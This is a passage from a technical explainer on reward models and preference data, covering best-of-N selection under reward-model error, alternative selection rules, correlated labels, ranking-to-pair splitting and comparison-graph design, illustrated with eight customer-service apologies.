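A larger pool is more likely to contain a good response, which shrinks the term C/N, but it is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one, which makes the other term grow. Suppose one apology in 100 is worthless but gets the maximum score of 1, and the reward model scores all the others correctly, somewhere below 1. The mean squared error is only 0.01, but the reward model picks a worthless apology whenever the pool contains one. That happens 8% of the time with 8 candidates, 63% of the time with 100, and almost always with 1,000.

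With the best choice of N, the loss from best-of-N is of order (Cε²)^(1/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better than order ε^(2/3) in the worst case. Another method achieves a loss of order √(Cε²), which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. If Cε² is 0.001, the loss is roughly 0.1 with best-of-N and 0.03 with the other method, ignoring constant factors.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, assume instead that the reward model has a small pairwise error. This is the share of random pairs that it orders differently from the true scores, with half an error where only one of the two has a tie. They measure the win rate, which is how often the pick beats a random response from the same language model. The loss in win rate is at most of order

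$$N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pair}}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{pair}}}\;+\;\text{the share of good responses still out of reach}$$

That share shrinks as N grows. They prove that when N is chosen well, no other method that samples and scores responses can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case.

These results are compatible because neither assumption implies the other. Multiplying every score by ten keeps every pair in the same order but makes the squared error very large. Conversely, if most responses are almost equally good, tiny errors can reorder many pairs while the squared error stays close to zero.

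The goals also differ. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a quality of 100 and all the others lie between 0 and 1. A method that misses the exceptional response but always returns one better than 99% of the rest has a win rate of about 99%. Finding the exceptional response would add only about a percentage point to the win rate, but about 99 points to the quality. Huang and colleagues' worst cases rely on such rare responses, which hardly affect the win rate. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss in expected quality.

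When responses are simply right or wrong, the two goals differ only by a constant factor, and both papers find that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal. Both also find that results get worse when N is too large. The win rate seems the more sensible goal for the shop's apologies, since the aim is an apology people prefer. Expected quality matters more if one rare response could be extremely valuable or costly, such as an apology that promises a refund of $10,000.

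### Less greedy ways to pick

Both papers propose a rule that doesn't get greedier as N grows. The one by Huang and colleagues, called InferenceTimePessimism, gives each response the weight

$$\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\text{score}-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

and returns a response at random, with a probability roughly proportional to its weight. The developer chooses β, and the method then sets λ so that the weights average 1. This caps how much likelier any response can become than it was under the language model, however many candidates there are. Sriraman and Block have a simpler rule, which is to choose a number M and return a random response from the top N/M. With M = 4, this means one of the best two out of 8, or one of the best 200 out of 800.

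A third option is soft best-of-N, which Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse. It returns each response with a probability proportional to e^(b × score). If b is zero the choice is random, and as b grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. For the eight apologies, if the reward model gives them their true scores, the chances are:

| Rule | A | B | C | D to H |
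|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random choice from the top quarter | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 1 | 30% | 28% | 18% | 24% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.25 | 53% | 43% | 3% | 0% |
| Soft best-of-N, b = 1 | 36% | 29% | 13% | 22% |
| Soft best-of-N, b = 4 | 68% | 31% | 1% | 0% |

All the softer rules do worse here, because the scores are correct and A is the best apology. They help only when the highest score is often an overestimate.

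The theory of soft best-of-N reflects this trade-off. Aminian and colleagues prove a guarantee for ordinary best-of-N that depends on the reward model's largest error on any response. Their guarantee for soft best-of-N depends on a quantity between the mean squared error and the largest squared error, plus a penalty that shrinks like 1/b. Ordinary best-of-N has the better guarantee when the reward model is perfect.

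Their experiment fits this pattern. A small language model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and another language model judged how harmless the selected responses were. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and soft selection reduced the decline. But harmlessness stayed close to 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1 at every setting, so soft selection did little to make up for the weak reward model.

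Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-N using 8,192 answers. The new method had higher average accuracy in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured InferenceTimePessimism, because they used its best β but did not tune N for best-of-N. A smaller N might have removed much of the difference.

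### Returning several responses

Under the Pass@k criterion, a selection succeeds if at least one of the k returned responses is right. This is easier to satisfy than finding exactly the right top k. For example, if the shop's employee sees two apologies and sends the better one, only one of them has to be good.

Returning more responses helps, but the worst-case loss can still grow with the size of the pool. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) keeps the assumption of a small mean squared error and adds that each prompt has a single best answer. It proves that returning the k highest-scored answers gives a worst-case loss of at least order √(Nε²/k), up to a constant maximum. In a large enough pool, k different bad answers can all have inflated scores. Majority voting, which returns the most frequent answers, can fail even with a perfect reward model if the language model often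 makes the same mistakes.

Their method combines the two:

1. Sample N responses and group those that give the same answer.
2. Discard every answer whose share of the sample is below a threshold.
3. Return the k remaining answers with the highest reward-model scores.

The threshold removes rare answers, where a large error adds little to the average error and so can easily go unnoticed. The loss is then at most of order

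$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2/k}$$

where ε_opt is the reward model's error on the best answer. No method can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Four times as many returned answers halve the second part, because k common answers must all be overrated for the selection to fail. They don't reduce ε_opt, since a best answer with too low a score can still miss the list.

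Di and colleagues tested this on 500 mathematics problems with 500 samples each:

| Answers returned | Best-of-N | Majority voting | Best-of-Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.6% | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| 3 | 88.8% | 88.4% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.2% |

The threshold here is 0.5% of the sample. When returning a single answer, Best-of-Majority beats majority voting by two problems out of 500, so its gain over best-of-N is more convincing. That gain almost disappears when the methods can return ten answers. On harder competition problems, best-of-N tended to get worse between 100 and 2,000 samples, while Best-of-Majority stayed fairly steady.

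The method works only when several responses give the same answer. Mathematics problems have short final answers that a program can match, but eight apologies will usually all be worded differently, so one would first have to group them by meaning. The theory doesn't cover errors in that grouping.

### Choosing N on held-out labels

The theoretical formulas for the best N contain quantities that nobody knows in advance, such as C and ε. A developer can instead measure how the quality of the pick changes with N on prompts that weren't part of the reward model's training. Gui and colleagues describe how to do this without sampling a new pool for every N. One needs a single pool of P responses per prompt, with a quality label for each. In a random subset of n responses from that pool, the response with the j-th lowest score comes first with probability

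$$\binom{j-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{P}{n}$$

For every n up to P, the expected quality of best-of-n is the sum of the labels weighted by these probabilities. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores apology H highest and ranks the other seven correctly. The expected quality is then 0.38 for a random apology, 0.57 for the best of two, 0.09 for the best of four and −1.6 for the best of eight, so the best n on this prompt is 2. A developer would average the expected quality at each n over many prompts, because the best n for a single prompt is mostly due to chance.

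The highest point of an estimated curve can also be due to chance, so Gui and colleagues choose the limit on one half of the data and check it on the other. In their tests with 32 responses per prompt, they set a limit only if the four highest-scored responses were worse on average than the whole pool. This criterion was about as good as ranking accuracy at predicting where a limit would help, and the limit performed about as well as soft best-of-N. However, the curve ends at P, so a rise up to 32 candidates doesn't rule out a fall at 200.

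Paying people to judge 32 apologies per prompt costs much more than having a program check 32 responses, so for apologies it is simpler to compare two values of N directly. For each held-out prompt, the developer shows a person the reward model's pick from 8 candidates and its pick from 32, skipping prompts where both picks are the same response. If the larger pool's pick wins 55% of the time on average, about 270 comparisons, each on a different prompt, are enough to tell which pool size gives better picks, as in the majority vote on apologies A and B.

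## What if the comparisons are not independent?

The guarantees so far rest on two independence assumptions. The first is that, once the true scores are fixed, the outcome of one comparison carries no information about the outcome of another. This fails when one person judges many pairs, or when a developer creates several pairs from a single ranking. The second, chosen–rejected independence, is that, given the prompt, knowing the chosen response in a pair doesn't help anyone guess the rejected one. This fails when, for example, someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

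Either failure may just make the scores less precise, in which case enough data still leads to the right pick. But it may also bias the scores, and then more data makes the wrong pick more certain.

### Labels from the same source

Suppose people vote on apologies A and B in groups of ten, and each group has its own supervisor. Some supervisors stress brevity and others warmth, so the votes within a group lean the same way. If any two votes from the same group have correlation ρ, then m votes in groups of c are worth only

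$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(c-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. The denominator is the factor by which the shared leanings increase the variance of the average vote. With 1,000 votes in groups of ten and ρ = 0.2, it is 2.8, so the votes are worth about 357. Settling A against B with 95% certainty took about 268 independent votes, and it now takes about 750. With only 268, the majority is right 84% of the time.

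Extra votes from the same groups hardly help. If each of the 100 groups casts 100 votes instead of ten, the effective number of votes rises only from 357 to 481, and it can't exceed 100/0.2 = 500. Ten times as many groups with ten votes each would raise it to 3,571.

For a reward model, the relevant correlation between errors can differ by feature. An annotator who tends to pick the left-hand response adds little shared error if the on-screen order is random. But an annotator who is unusually fond of compensation makes the same kind of error on every pair that differs in compensation.

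Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that nobody has directly measured how large these correlations are in real preference data. Their illustration shows that even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. If 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200 with shared conditions, an assumed correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size to 48.

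Researchers publish how often labellers agree, but agreement rates can't show whether their judgments are independent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained with RLHF, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Independent judges would agree that often if the better response won 84% of the time on every pair. But judges would also agree that often on pairs of *equally* good responses if their votes had a correlation of 0.45. Researchers could distinguish these cases by checking whether people from the same group agree more often than people from different groups. That requires knowing who gave each label, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that datasets don't reliably include this.

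For 44 cases, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares an average that counts every pair equally with one that counts every annotator equally. The two differ by less than one point in each category, so the averages do not depend much on a few prolific annotators, although each annotator's labels could still be correlated.

This dependence only widens the error bars as long as the groups' leanings cancel out, which they don't if every supervisor stresses warmth. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula for this case, if a fraction f of the labels comes from raters whose probability of preferring a response is shifted by δ, the overall share of votes for that response shifts by fδ, whatever the correlation. For example, if 40% of the labels come from raters who are 15 percentage points less likely to choose A over the warmer B, A's share falls from 55% to 49%, and a large enough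 vote will almost certainly pick B. The same shift would lower A's share against C from 73% to 67%, which doesn't change the winner. A modest shared bias therefore matters mostly when the vote is close, as it often is when choosing the single best response.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that distressing work makes raters favour responses that validate the user's feelings. They present this as a hypothesis to test and have no direct evidence of it in preference data.

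### Pairs cut from one ranking

A developer can also ask one person to rank several responses and then split the ranking into pairs. A ranking of A, B, C and D gives six pairs, but they are not independent. If the person puts A above B and B above C, then A must be above C, so that third pair adds no information. Six independent judgements could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of these are possible rankings. The other 40 are contradictory, for example because they put A above B, B above C and C above A.

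The usual model for rankings is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry. The person picks the best response with probability proportional to e^score, then the best of the rest in the same way, and so on:

$$P(A\succ B\succ C\succ D)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}}\cdot\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}}\cdot\frac{e^{r_C}}{e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}}$$

With the apologies' true scores, this is 0.41 × 0.57 × 0.60, or 14%. Multiplying the six pairwise win probabilities, as if the pairs were independent, gives 10%.

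One can fit scores either to whole rankings with this formula or to the split pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. If the responses are about equally good and the Plackett–Luce model holds, the precision of the resulting scores shows how many independent comparisons one ranking is worth:

| Responses ranked | Pairs | Worth, fitting the whole ranking | Worth, fitting the split pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
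| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Error bars calculated as if the 36 pairs were independent are too narrow by a factor of about 1.8. Ranking is still a good use of an annotator's time, because ranking four responses provides the equivalent of 3.8 independent comparisons, while judging the same four as two separate pairs provides two.

Splitting rankings into pairs loses little precision here, 6% with four responses and 12% with nine. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' proof that both methods converge to the true weights, and that fitting whole rankings has the smaller variance when there is enough data. In their simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, the advantage of fitting whole rankings was larger for rankings of nine responses than for rankings of four. Their error bound is worse for whole rankings, but they think this is because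 their proof is loose.

How training uses the pairs may be a bigger problem in practice. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They attribute this partly to repetition. When nine responses are ranked, each appears in eight pairs, so the model trains on the same text eight times per pass. Putting all the pairs from a prompt into a single training step and averaging the losses stopped the overfitting, and the model had to process each response only once.

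Averaging also gives every prompt the same total weight, however many responses it has. By the figures in the table, a ranking of nine responses holds three times as much information as a ranking of four, but shuffling the pairs would give it six times the weight. Equal weight per prompt is therefore too cautious if the ranking is the only source of dependence. It makes more sense if annotators sometimes misread a prompt, since a misreading would affect every pair from that prompt.

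### Some ways of splitting give wrong scores

Using all the pairs from complete rankings loses some precision but still leads to the right scores, while using only some of the pairs may lead to wrong ones. *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues) proves that under the Plackett–Luce model, comparing only neighbours in each ranking gives wrong scores even with unlimited data, unless all the responses are equally good. Take three responses with strengths (e^score) of 4, 2 and 1. The best beats the worst in 80% of direct comparisons, but in only 73% of the rankings where the two are neighbours. The 73% leaves out the rankings in which the best comes first and the worst last, because the third response is between them.

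Incomplete rankings cause similar trouble. Suppose a person marks the best and the worst of four responses and leaves the middle two unordered. This gives five pairwise results, since the best beats the other three and the middle two each beat the worst. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) explains which of these are safe to use. Its method takes each response whose position relative to every other response is known, pairs it with everything ranked below it, and gives those pairs equal weight. Here that keeps the best response's three wins and discards the middle two's wins over the worst. If the responses have strengths 4, 2, 2 and 1, the strongest should beat the weakest 80% of the time. But in cases where one of those two is marked worst and the other is in the middle, the strongest is ahead 85% of the time.

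Such errors may not reverse the order of any two responses by themselves, but they can still change which response a reward model picks, because the model adds up the weights of several features. For example, if it gives compensation too much weight relative to a good explanation, it may score an apology that offers compensation above a better one that explains what happened.

Khetan and Oh also derived weights for the safe pairs. In simulations with lists of each person's top choices, fitting the weighted pairs worked as well as fitting the whole rankings. Their error bound depends on the number of usable positions, not the number of pairs, so a complete ranking of four items counts as three positions. When they drew random pairs from incomplete rankings and weighted them equally, the estimated scores did not converge to the true ones. With little data, though, biased estimates can have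 less error because they vary less. A developer with sparse data might reasonably accept a small bias to avoid discarding pairs.

The right split also depends on the model of people's errors. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, found that one should use all pairs with equal weights when errors follow a symmetric distribution such as the normal. That choice also works under the Plackett–Luce model, so it is the safer default for complete rankings. To get independent comparisons, one can choose non-overlapping pairs in advance, such as A with B and C with D, and use only those results from the ranking. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) notes that these are independent under the Plackett–Luce model. But this method gives only two comparisons from a ranking worth nearly four.

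### Chosen–rejected independence

The second assumption has an exact link to the Bradley–Terry model. Consider all the pairs in a dataset that contain the same two responses to the same prompt, and take the share in which the first is the chosen one. Pukdee and colleagues proved two things about these shares:

- If the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt, the shares fit the Bradley–Terry model for some score.
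- If the shares fit the Bradley–Terry model, some process with independent chosen and rejected responses would produce the same shares. The actual data need not have come from such a process.

The first part takes only a line of algebra. Let p₊(y) be the probability that y is the chosen response to the prompt and p₋(y) the probability that it is the rejected one. Under independence, the odds of y being chosen over y′ are

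$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y')\,p_-(y)}$$

and the logarithm of this is a difference between two scores, with

$$r(y)=\log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}$$

If a response makes up 30% of the chosen responses to a prompt and 10% of the rejected ones, its score is log 3, or about 1.1. Conversely, one can take any distribution of rejected responses, multiply each probability by e^score, and rescale the results to add up to one. This gives the distribution of chosen responses.

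The score is thus the log ratio of how often a response is chosen to how often it is rejected, and the theorem doesn't require this ratio to measure quality. Pukdee and colleagues point out that a developer can ensure independence by taking chosen responses from a good generator and rejected ones from a bad one. Suppose the good generator greets the customer by name 90% of the time and the bad one 30% of the time. If greetings are unrelated to everything else in the response, a greeting adds log 21, or about 3, to the score, although nobody said they preferred it. If G were the only apology with a greeting, and the model had otherwise learned the true scores, it would score G above A and pick the second-worst apology, even though the data fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

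Ordinary human comparisons show why the second part of the theorem needs its caveat. Say half of a model's responses are good and half are bad, with a score gap of 3, and people compare random pairs according to the Bradley–Terry model. A good response then beats a bad one in 47.6% of all pairs. If chosen and rejected responses were independent, that figure would be 52.7%. So the data violates independence even though the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Training on it still recovers the true gap of 3, but the log ratio would give only 1.95, because that formula requires independence. A violation is therefore a reason to check how the pairs came about, not proof that the scores are wrong. (In best-of-N preference data, where both responses come from the same set of candidates, the exact Bradley–Terry form generally fails but becomes a better approximation as N grows, as Pukdee, Balcan and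 Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, proved.)

When no scores fit the shares exactly, training finds the scores whose predicted win probabilities are closest to them, measured by KL divergence, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. Pukdee and colleagues simulated this by distorting the preferences in a way that left the best-fitting scores unchanged. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the error in the scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07, about as low as without the distortion. But the predicted win probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 without the distortion. Because they designed the distortion not to harm the ranking, the result doesn't show that a poor fit is harmless in general.

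### Chosen responses made by editing

Pukdee and colleagues give edited pairs as an example of a strong violation of independence. For example, an employee might take draft apologies, add an offer of compensation to each, and record the edited version as chosen and the draft as rejected. Each chosen response is then a near-copy of its rejected partner, so one almost determines the other.

These pairs cause two problems for a reward model. The responses in each pair differ only in compensation, so connectivity is low for candidates that differ in other ways. The edited version also wins every time, so training on these pairs alone pushes the weight on compensation towards infinity, even if people would prefer compensation only 73% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 1.

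Mixing in ordinary comparisons reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. If there are four edited pairs for every ordinary pair that differs only in compensation, the response with compensation wins 95% of the time overall, which gives a weight of 2.9. If E is the only one of the eight apologies that offers compensation, and the other weights are correct, its score rises from 0.3 to about 2.2. The model then returns E instead of A, and collecting more data in the same proportions will not change that.

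The labels cause this problem more than the editing does. If people compare each draft with its edited version without knowing which is which, they will prefer the response with the compensation about 73% of the time, and the weight will stay at 1 however many such pairs there are. The chosen and rejected responses are still not independent, because they are near-copies, but the Bradley–Terry model can hold. Edited pairs with real judgements are even a precise way to learn the value of one feature, because the two responses are otherwise the same.

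## What if the compared pairs were not chosen at random?

The bounds for finding the top k responses assume randomly chosen pairs, which give every response a similar number of opponents. With 200 responses and a quarter of all pairs compared, the average response meets about 50 others, and about nine in ten meet between 40 and 60. Random choice also avoids bottlenecks, where only a few comparisons link one large group of responses to another. Pairs in real preference data are rarely random. People compare some responses far more often than others, and many developers deliberately pair the best response they have with a worse one.

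### Stars, chains and random pairs

Suppose the shop pays for 700 judgements on eight apologies that are all about equally good. It could compare one apology with each of the other seven, which gives a star-shaped graph. It could line the apologies up and compare only neighbours, which gives a chain. It could let each apology meet three others, with the lines arranged like the edges of a cube. Or it could pick one of the 28 pairs at random for every judgement. The standard errors of the estimated score gaps are then:

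| Design | Pairs compared | λ₂ | Most precise gap | Least precise gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 7 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Star | 7 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Cube | 12 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Random pairs | 28 | 0.29 | about 0.20 | about 0.20 |

Here λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, divided by the number of pairs compared. A small λ₂ means the graph has a bottleneck.

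On the chain, the gap between the two ends is the sum of seven estimated gaps, so it contains the errors of all seven. If the apologies at the two ends are 0.2 apart, like A and B, the chain puts the better one first 65% of the time, compared with 84% for random pairs. A chain of eight needs seven times as many judgements as random pairs to compare its two ends with the same precision, and a chain of 64 needs 63 times as many. A star never needs more than twice as many as random pairs, whatever its size.

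If the shop picks only 12 of the 28 pairs at random, the same number as in the cube, the graph has about an 8% chance of being in separate pieces.

The choice of hub in a star also matters when scores differ. With the apologies' actual scores, the standard error of the gap between A and B is 0.38 if E is the hub and 0.84 if H is the hub, because comparisons with H are so lopsided that they provide little information.

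Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how the shape of the graph affects the error for any number of responses. Averaged over the pairs that people compared, the squared error of the estimated gaps is of order N/m on every connected graph. (This is why the best-measured gaps in the table are equally precise in all four designs.) But the total squared error of all N scores can be as large as order

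$$\frac{N}{\lambda_2\,m}$$

The largest possible λ₂ is of order 1/N, which gives a total error of order N²/m. Complete graphs and stars achieve this, as do expanders, in which each response has few opponents but there is no bottleneck. A developer can therefore get near-optimal accuracy by comparing only a small share of the possible pairs. On a chain, by contrast, every method has a worst-case error of at least order N³/m.

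The same lower bound holds when two groups are each fully compared internally but only one compared pair links them. Suppose 100 responses come from two language models, 50 from each, and people compare all pairs within each group but only one pair across. Of 100,000 judgements, about 41 fall on the pair across, so the estimated difference between the groups has a standard error of 0.31. With randomly chosen pairs, the standard error would be 0.06 for the difference between any two responses. Matching that precision without changing which pairs are compared would take about 25 times as much data.

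Shah and colleagues also tested five graph shapes on crowd workers, who estimated the areas of circles, people's ages and distances between cities. The complete graph generally gave the smallest errors and the chain the largest, as predicted. These results concern the total error, which can be small even when one score near the top is badly wrong.

### Extra comparisons that nobody planned

Suppose the data starts with a good random design, and someone then adds more comparisons for any pairs they choose. The added judgements also follow the Bradley–Terry model. This covers a common case, in which every pair has at least a chance q of being compared but popular pairs have a higher chance.

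Adding more data can make simple methods, such as counting wins, pick the wrong response. If people compare every pair of apologies 100 times, A comes first with 575 expected wins. If someone then adds 300 comparisons of E with H, E moves ahead with 597 expected wins.

Maximum likelihood takes the opponents into account, so it avoids the error in this example. But the standard proof for random graphs assumes that the lines are independent of each other and that responses have similar numbers of opponents. Someone who adds lines after seeing the graph can violate both assumptions. In some related problems, such as filling in the missing entries of a matrix, added data makes the standard methods themselves fail.

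Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary*, get round this by giving the compared pairs different weights:

1. Give each compared pair a weight between 0 and 1.
2. Allow no response a total weight above 2Nq, about twice its expected number of opponents in the random design.
3. Among all such weights, find ones that make the second-smallest eigenvalue of the weighted Laplacian close to as large as possible. This step ignores who won.
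4. Fit the scores by maximum likelihood, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight, and return the top k.

The method doesn't need to identify which comparisons someone added. Giving weight 1 to the original random pairs and 0 to the rest would satisfy the limits and produce a large eigenvalue. The weights the method finds are therefore nearly as good or better, even if they are very different.

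If the random part contains enough comparisons, the largest error in the scores is at most of order √(log N/(NqL)) with high probability, where L is the number of judgements per pair. This is the same order as for purely random data. When the scores lie in a fixed range and the gap Δ is below about 1/log N, the number of comparisons needed to find the top k also has the optimal order, N log N/Δ². For larger gaps, it may exceed the optimum by a factor of up to log²N, which is about 28 for 200 responses. The guarantee depends only on the random comparisons, although the added ones also carry information. Lowering a pair's weight discards some of that information. The method also needs a value for q, which a developer who didn't design the data may not know.

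Yang and colleagues ran a simulation with 200 responses, ten of them better than the rest by the same gap. They first compared a random quarter of all pairs, ten times each. They then chose 66 responses from each half of the list and added every missing comparison within each set of 66, which created two dense clusters. In 50 trials for each gap size, they measured how much of the top ten their method found using all the data, and how much ordinary maximum likelihood found using only the random comparisons. They didn't run ordinary maximum likelihood on the enlarged data, so the simulation can't show whether the weights are needed.

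Unweighted maximum likelihood looks like a sensible default. With many judgements per pair, the variance of an estimated gap between two responses behaves like the electrical resistance between two points in a network. Adding a wire never raises the resistance, so extra comparisons could harm the unweighted method only when there are few judgements per pair. Yang and colleagues leave open whether that happens, but they prove that the method succeeds when people compare responses within the same cluster more often than responses from different clusters. Yang and Ma's later guarantees for arbitrary graphs depend on how well connected the graph is, and adding comparisons can't make it less connected.

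### Guarantees for any connected graph

Some designs contain no random part at all. Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, assume only that the graph is connected. If there are enough judgements per pair, the largest error of penalised maximum likelihood is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac{e^{2\kappa}}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{d_{\max}}{d_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{N}{L}}\;+\;\frac{e^{\kappa}}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{d_{\max}\log N}{L}}$$

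Here λ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian before dividing by the number of pairs, and d_max and d_min are the largest and smallest numbers of opponents that any response has. The formula leaves out the penalty and a small correction for the range of scores. The exponent κ is the largest true gap between two responses that people compared. For the apologies, comparing only neighbours in the true order gives κ = 0.8 and a factor e^{2κ} of about 5. Comparing A directly with H gives κ = 3.6 and a factor of about 1,300. Comparing responses of similar quality can therefore lower this factor, but if the comparisons form a long chain, the small λ may cancel the benefit.

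The bound is loose even where the method works well. Yang and colleagues point out that for a random graph it requires 1/q times as many comparisons as necessary, or 20 times as many when people compare 5% of the pairs. Chen, Fan and colleagues had already proved that the same method doesn't need these extra comparisons, so the excess comes from the proof. The bound is also loose for a star of 100 responses of similar quality, where its first term is about 990/√L, leaving out the constant, but the typical largest error is near 5/√L by direct calculation.

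A 2023 analysis by Yanxi Chen also gives a bound for arbitrary graphs, and the reweighting method builds on that analysis. Yang and colleagues say Chen's bound is loose for random graphs too, and that it depends on complicated functions of the graph that are hard to interpret. Their own bound instead uses eigenvalues and numbers of opponents, and it is tight for random graphs.

So a weak guarantee does not prove that a design is bad. The established failures are more specific. No method can rank responses against each other when they lie in disconnected parts of the comparison graph, every method has a larger worst-case error on a long chain or across a narrow bottleneck, and counting wins is unreliable when responses face different opponents. For any particular design, one can compute the standard errors, as in the table for the eight apologies.

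### The scores that best-of-N preference data produces

For a reward model with shared features, the shape of the comparison graph matters less than which differences between responses appear in the pairs. Developers often deliberately influence these differences by building best-of-N preference data. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best as the chosen response, and the rejected response is either a random pick from the rest (best-vs-random) or the worst (best-vs-worst). With N = 2, both methods produce ordinary pairs.

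Pukdee and colleagues analysed what a reward model learns from such data when the judge never makes a mistake. They started with a simpler version, in which the rejected response is a fresh sample from the language model and may even be better than the chosen one. The chosen and rejected responses are then independent, so the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, with the log ratio of chosen to rejected frequency as the score. Let F(y) be the share of the language model's responses that are no better than y, and F⁻(y) the share that are strictly worse. A response is the best of N with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N, which gives

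$$r(y)=\log\frac{F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N}{F(y)-F^-(y)}$$

up to a constant for each prompt. This score always increases with true quality, so a model that learns it perfectly also ranks perfectly. But its size depends only on where a response stands among the language model's responses, and by how much one response beats another makes no difference. If the language model writes each of the eight apologies equally often and N is 4, the learned gap between A and B is 0.43 and that between B and C is 0.50. The true gaps are 0.2 and 0.8.

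In real best-vs-random or best-vs-worst data, both responses come from the same N candidates, so the chosen one is always better, and the same response wins every time a given pair appears. The Bradley–Terry model can't fit this exactly with finite scores, so what a flexible reward model learns depends on what limits its scores, such as its architecture or the length of training.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the scores are bounded, the difference from the simpler version shrinks as N grows. The mean squared difference between the two sets of gaps is at most of order 1/N for best-vs-random, and it shrinks exponentially for best-vs-worst. This is because a fresh sample seldom beats the best of many candidates, so it hardly matters whether the data can include such cases. However, the average is over the training pairs, and with a large N, nearly all best-vs-worst pairs contain the very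 best and the very worst response. The second result therefore gives little information about the order of the responses in between.

### Wider gaps but fewer kinds of comparison

In the simpler version, the learned gap between two responses is

$$N\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}+\text{a bounded term}$$

It grows linearly with N, and faster when the language model writes many responses of intermediate quality. Wider gaps make the order easier to learn.

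The price is that the pairs cover fewer kinds of comparison. Again with eight equally frequent apologies, a middling one such as D appears in these shares of the pairs:

| N | Learned gap between A and B | Best-vs-random pairs with D | Best-vs-worst pairs with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 23% | 13% |
| 8 | 0.99 | 17% | 2.3% |
| 16 | 2.10 | 15% | 0.05% |

With best-vs-worst data, D almost disappears, and the graph shrinks towards a single line between A and H. Connectivity, which measures how well the training pairs determine the gaps that matter in use, then falls exponentially. With best-vs-random data, the graph approaches a star with A as its hub, which is fairly well connected. If each apology has its own free score and the test pairs are random, connectivity falls only from 1 to 0.5, however large N becomes.

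Pukdee and colleagues describe connectivity in the simpler version as exponentially small in N. But their theorem gives an exponentially small lower bound and an upper bound with a term that doesn't shrink with N, so it doesn't prove that connectivity collapses. The simpler version also approaches a star, so the eight apologies are a counterexample to a general collapse.

They combine both effects in a bound on pairwise accuracy, which holds with high probability:

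$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\max_{t>0}\left[\Pr\left(\left|\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}\right|\ge t+\frac{M}{N}\right)-\frac{c\cdot\text{Comp}}{N^2t^2\lambda}\right]$$

M and c are constants, λ is the connectivity, and Comp is the same quantity as in the earlier bound. A larger N helps as long as N²λ increases. The wider gaps help a lot when pairs are scarce, because Comp is large, but less when pairs are plentiful and Comp is already small.

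A larger N also worsens the bound in a way the formula doesn't show. The reward model must be able to represent the target score, whose range grows with N, and Comp worsens exponentially with that range. For the eight apologies, the range is 2.7 at N = 2 and 33 at N = 16. The bound is therefore probably useless for large N, even where connectivity stays high.

### What the experiments found

Pukdee and colleagues first tested the trade-off in the same kind of 16-item simulation as before, in the simpler version with independent rejected responses. With few training pairs, a larger N gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs on, N = 2 matched or beat larger values, and at 131,072 pairs its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of N = 8.

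This crossover happened with data that was far from sparse. Sixteen prompts with 16 possible responses each have only 1,920 distinct pairs, so 131,072 training pairs cover each distinct pair 68 times on average.

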